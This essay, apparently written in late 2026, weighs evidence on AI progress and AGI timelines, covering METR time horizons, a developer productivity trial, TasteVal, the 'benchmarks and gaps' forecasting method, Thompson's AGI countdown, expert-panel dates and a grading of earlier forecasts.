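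Errors also accumulate over long tasks, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent that never recovers from an error has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It could raise that to 90% by noticing and correcting nine out of ten of its errors, even if it made just as many. This is difficult in real work when nobody tells the agent about an error until weeks later.

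Random slips can't explain all of a model's failures, though. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If it had only slipped occasionally, it should have succeeded at least sometimes on nearly all of them. It evidently lacked something that particular tasks required, so running it again on those tasks would not have helped.

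AI can perform much worse on real work than benchmark scores suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines recent internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff gave to AI. At OpenAI, the models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, the figure was nine minutes. Estimates derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

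Part of that difference comes from whose time each side counts. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. If so, a factor of three or four remains. The 80% point may also be misleading for messy work, where a model can fail a ten-minute task because the request was unclear and still finish many tasks that take a day. In METR's formula, this pattern corresponds to a low value of b. With b at 0.4, a model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes has a 50% horizon of over eight hours.

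Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts, so the gap between the two is widening. This is harder to explain away than Naam's other finding. Staff may have started to delegate harder or vaguer tasks as the models improved, which would hold the success rate down. But nobody has shown that this accounts for the slower growth, and four months of data from one company is limited evidence either way.

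### Developers with and without AI

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by measuring what happens when people use AI in their own jobs. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to make them considerably faster, and afterward they still thought it had saved them about 20% of their time.

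The trial is strong evidence that benchmark scores overstated how useful AI was to these programmers. The leading models of the time could already do many of METR's hour-long test tasks. But the programmers had years of knowledge about their projects that the models lacked, and they spent time explaining the task and then checking and repairing the result. The trial doesn't show that AI slows down beginners or people working on unfamiliar code.

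METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer models, but its *February 2026 progress report* (METR, 2026) states that many more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from it, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. METR also reported that many developers now run several agents at once, so the time spent on any single task is hard to define. METR believes AI probably helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but considers its new data an unreliable measure of how much.

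In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller change in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Looking back, they put this gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

The 1.3 figure refers to the period when METR's trial found a slowdown. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the survey asked different people about a different quantity. But the survey depends on the same sort of judgment that people in the trial got wrong. Even immediately after finishing the work, they were mistaken about whether AI had made them faster at all. The reported rise from 1.3 to 2 is probably better evidence than either number alone, provided that people overestimated by about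 the same amount each time.

### Research without an answer key

Benchmark questions usually have known answers, while researchers must decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill directly on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent always ran them, so a model could not score higher just by programming better. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 recruited experts on each task.

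This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That rate implies that the leading models were only about a quarter as efficient as the experts at the start of that period. The gain therefore extends well beyond problems with short, checkable answers, which counts against the view that only test-taking has improved. Still, all eight tasks were in AI research, where a computer can measure whether an experiment has worked, which is seldom possible in fields such as history or personnel management. TasteVal also counts only the computation that the experiments used, which is just part of the resources the research requires.

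An earlier comparison that counted the full cost was much less favorable to AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human work, mostly on ideas that fail. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000, enough to pay for about a 4% improvement by people at that rate. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved 1% and 1.5%.

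Both results can be right, because those models are older than Opus 5.5 and people had already found most of the easy improvements in the contest. The contest was probably closer to research at a leading company, where many clever people have already tried the obvious ideas.

### The "benchmarks and gaps" method

Forecasters need assumptions to turn results like these into dates, and they can make those assumptions more or less explicit. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. One method behind its dates, "benchmarks and gaps", tries to predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do the programming at a leading AI company better, faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineers.

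The forecasters began with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. They extended the trend in scores to the point where the test would be saturated. They did not assume that a superhuman coder would exist on that date. Instead, they listed ways in which the job is harder than the test, such as longer projects, larger codebases, less feedback, several projects at once and the need to be cheap and fast. They then estimated how long each gap would take to close, with an allowance for gaps they had missed, and shortened the total because AI would be speeding up the research. In simplified form,

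D = S + (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / v

where D is the arrival date, S is the date of saturation, each g is the time needed for one gap and v is how much AI speeds up the work.

Suppose the test is saturated in January 2027, there are six gaps of four months each, and v is 1.5. The gaps take 24 / 1.5 = 16 months, so the superhuman coder arrives in May 2028. If each gap is a year instead of four months, it arrives in January 2031, even though the test scores are the same. The original forecasters used ranges for these quantities and ran many simulations, which produced a spread of dates, but that spread still depended largely on their judgment about the gaps.

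The method is more transparent than extrapolating scores to 100% and calling the result AGI, because the test's shortcomings are listed and a critic can dispute one gap without rejecting the rest. Its main weakness is that the list may be incomplete. Dwarkesh Patel's complaint about continual learning applies here too, since people may discover the most important gap only after closing the others.

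Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that many readers took METR's time-horizon chart as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away, though the study itself said little about AGI. Using time horizons to forecast AGI also requires a judgment about what length of task is long enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, called this a huge weakness of their own model, because they did not know what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

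### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

In November the AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. With such an AI, a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up the AI and employ the best researchers in the world. They checked this forecast against several simple extrapolations.

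| What they extrapolated | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Speedup that staff report from AI | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods share some evidence and one big assumption, that recent trends will continue. Only the third method uses a general index of benchmark scores. The others rely on signs of how much AI already helps with research, which are closer to what the forecasters want to predict but harder for outsiders to check.

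The evidence that most influenced Lifland and colleagues was METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

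Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that METR's plausible range for the overall speedup is 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public report. METR admits readers must therefore rely heavily on its judgment. METR had ruled out greater computing power as the source of the acceleration, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. If they are right, the best reason for the new forecast is considerably weaker. Outsiders can't settle the question without the reasoning Anthropic removed.

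### A countdown that stands at 98%

Alan Thompson, an AI consultant, publishes a much simpler forecast. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* gives progress toward AGI as a single percentage, which was 94% in July 2025, 97% in January 2026 and 98% in July 2026. Thompson defines AGI as a system that can match an average person in practically every field, including physical tasks such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture. He kept the countdown at 94% after AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the 2025 mathematics olympiad, and most of the later increases were for advances in robotics.

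The definition is reasonable, and it explains why most reasoning scores don't affect the countdown. But while the countdown cites a news item for each increase, it doesn't list which abilities make up the 100% or how much each is worth, so another person with the same definition and the same news could defend 60%. It stayed at 97% through several robot announcements in the first half of 2026, then rose to 98% because of one in July. That robot could screw in a light bulb on only 36% of attempts, and the furniture test was still open.

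Projecting when the countdown will reach 100% is meaningful only if each point represents the same amount of progress. As Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, we can't assume this even for scores on a fixed set of tests, and the countdown isn't based on a fixed set. The projected date also depends on the period used. The countdown rose four points in the year to July 2026. At that rate, it would reach 100% in January 2027. But only one of those points came in the second half of that year, and at that slower rate it would reach 100% in July 2027.

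Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability score has a milder form of the same problem. Its list of abilities is published and its weights are fixed, so others can dispute a model's 57%. But the score can't be used to measure how far away AGI is, because nobody knows whether the ten points for memory will take as long to gain as the ten for mathematics.

Thompson's page also shows how much the arrival date depends on the definition of AGI. In March 2026, with the countdown at 97%, Mark Gubrud said, "I invented the term, and I say we have achieved AGI."

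### 2027 or 2050

Other forecasters put the date decades later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. The median among superforecasters, who are chosen for their good record of predicting other events, was 2047.

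Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their milestone is harder in most respects, since it compares AI with the very best people. The panel's question is stricter in one way, because it covers every occupation and a single one could delay the date. The difference in definitions should therefore have made the panel's date earlier, if anything, so it can't explain why that date is about two decades later.

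Definitions do explain some smaller differences between forecasts. In July, Metaculus forecasts for "weakly general" AI and a more demanding kind were about three years apart. Lifland and colleagues seem to expect only a short interval between AI that can replace researchers and AI that can replace nearly all desk workers. For them, the research milestone matters because automated researchers would quickly develop the remaining capabilities.

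Some of the gap may come from timing, because the panel responded in April and May 2026, before Astra, the Navier–Stokes result and METR's investigation of Anthropic. Since Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast so much in three months, the panel might well give earlier dates today. But new results alone would be unlikely to move the median by 20 years.

The rest is mostly disagreement about how much the tests show. If Naam is right that benchmark-based estimates of time horizons are 33 times too long for real work, they are off by about five doublings. If the real horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, that error delays any given milestone by only 18 months. At seven months per doubling, the delay is about three years. A sceptic who defends 2050 therefore needs more than the present difference between tests and work. They have to argue that growth on real tasks is much slower than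 on tests, as Naam does, or that it will stop, or that the ability to do longer tasks won't amount to the ability to do whole jobs.

There are reasonable arguments for all three. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, made a version of the last one early in 2026, when many forecasters were moving their dates later. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reports his view that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require many more practical skills for dealing with real-world complexity, and that enormous inertia will delay complete social change. But the second point is about how fast society adopts AI. AGI could exist for years before most employers use it, so people who expect slow adoption may not disagree with people who expect early AGI.

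### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts for 2050 can't be graded yet, but several earlier ones based on scores and trends can. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the first year of the AI 2027 scenario, whose predictions included scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good reasons to expect an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* what the old trend implied for the end of 2026.

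| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (a survey of forecasters) | 88% | 81% |
| Time horizon, August 2025 (the fast case Greenblatt considered) | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 (the 2019–2025 trend) | Under 20 hours | About a working week by November |

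The three predictions about scores in 2025 were too optimistic, as was Chollet's guess about o3's performance on ARC-AGI-2. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. The trend for 2026 then proved too slow. Within weeks of making her own forecasts, Cotra had felt that they were much too conservative.

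The forecasters' dates have moved back and forth as a result. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By November he and his colleagues expected automated research, a harder milestone, in 2027. It is sensible to change a forecast in response to evidence, but a date that can move by more than a year in a few months deserves wide error bars, whether it last moved earlier or later.

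All five settled forecasts concern test results or revenue, and none concerns AGI or the replacement of a whole occupation. A good record on them is only modest evidence of skill at forecasting those outcomes, which also requires judging the gaps between test scores and real work. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be a better test of that judgment. It will be fairly easy to grade as wrong if the leading AI companies are still competing to hire human researchers at the end of that year.
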